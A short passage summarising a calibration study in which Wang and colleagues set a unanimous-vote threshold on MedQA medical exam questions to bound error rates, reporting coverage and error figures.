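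Wang and colleagues wanted a threshold for unanimous answers that would statistically guarantee an error rate below a chosen limit. When they combined calibration questions from two medical exam sets, no threshold gave this guarantee at any limit they tried, because the two sets had different error rates. When they calibrated on MedQA alone with a limit of 15%, they could answer 55% of the questions with unanimous votes, and 9.0% of those answers were wrong. With 875 more MedQA calibration questions, they could answer 89%.
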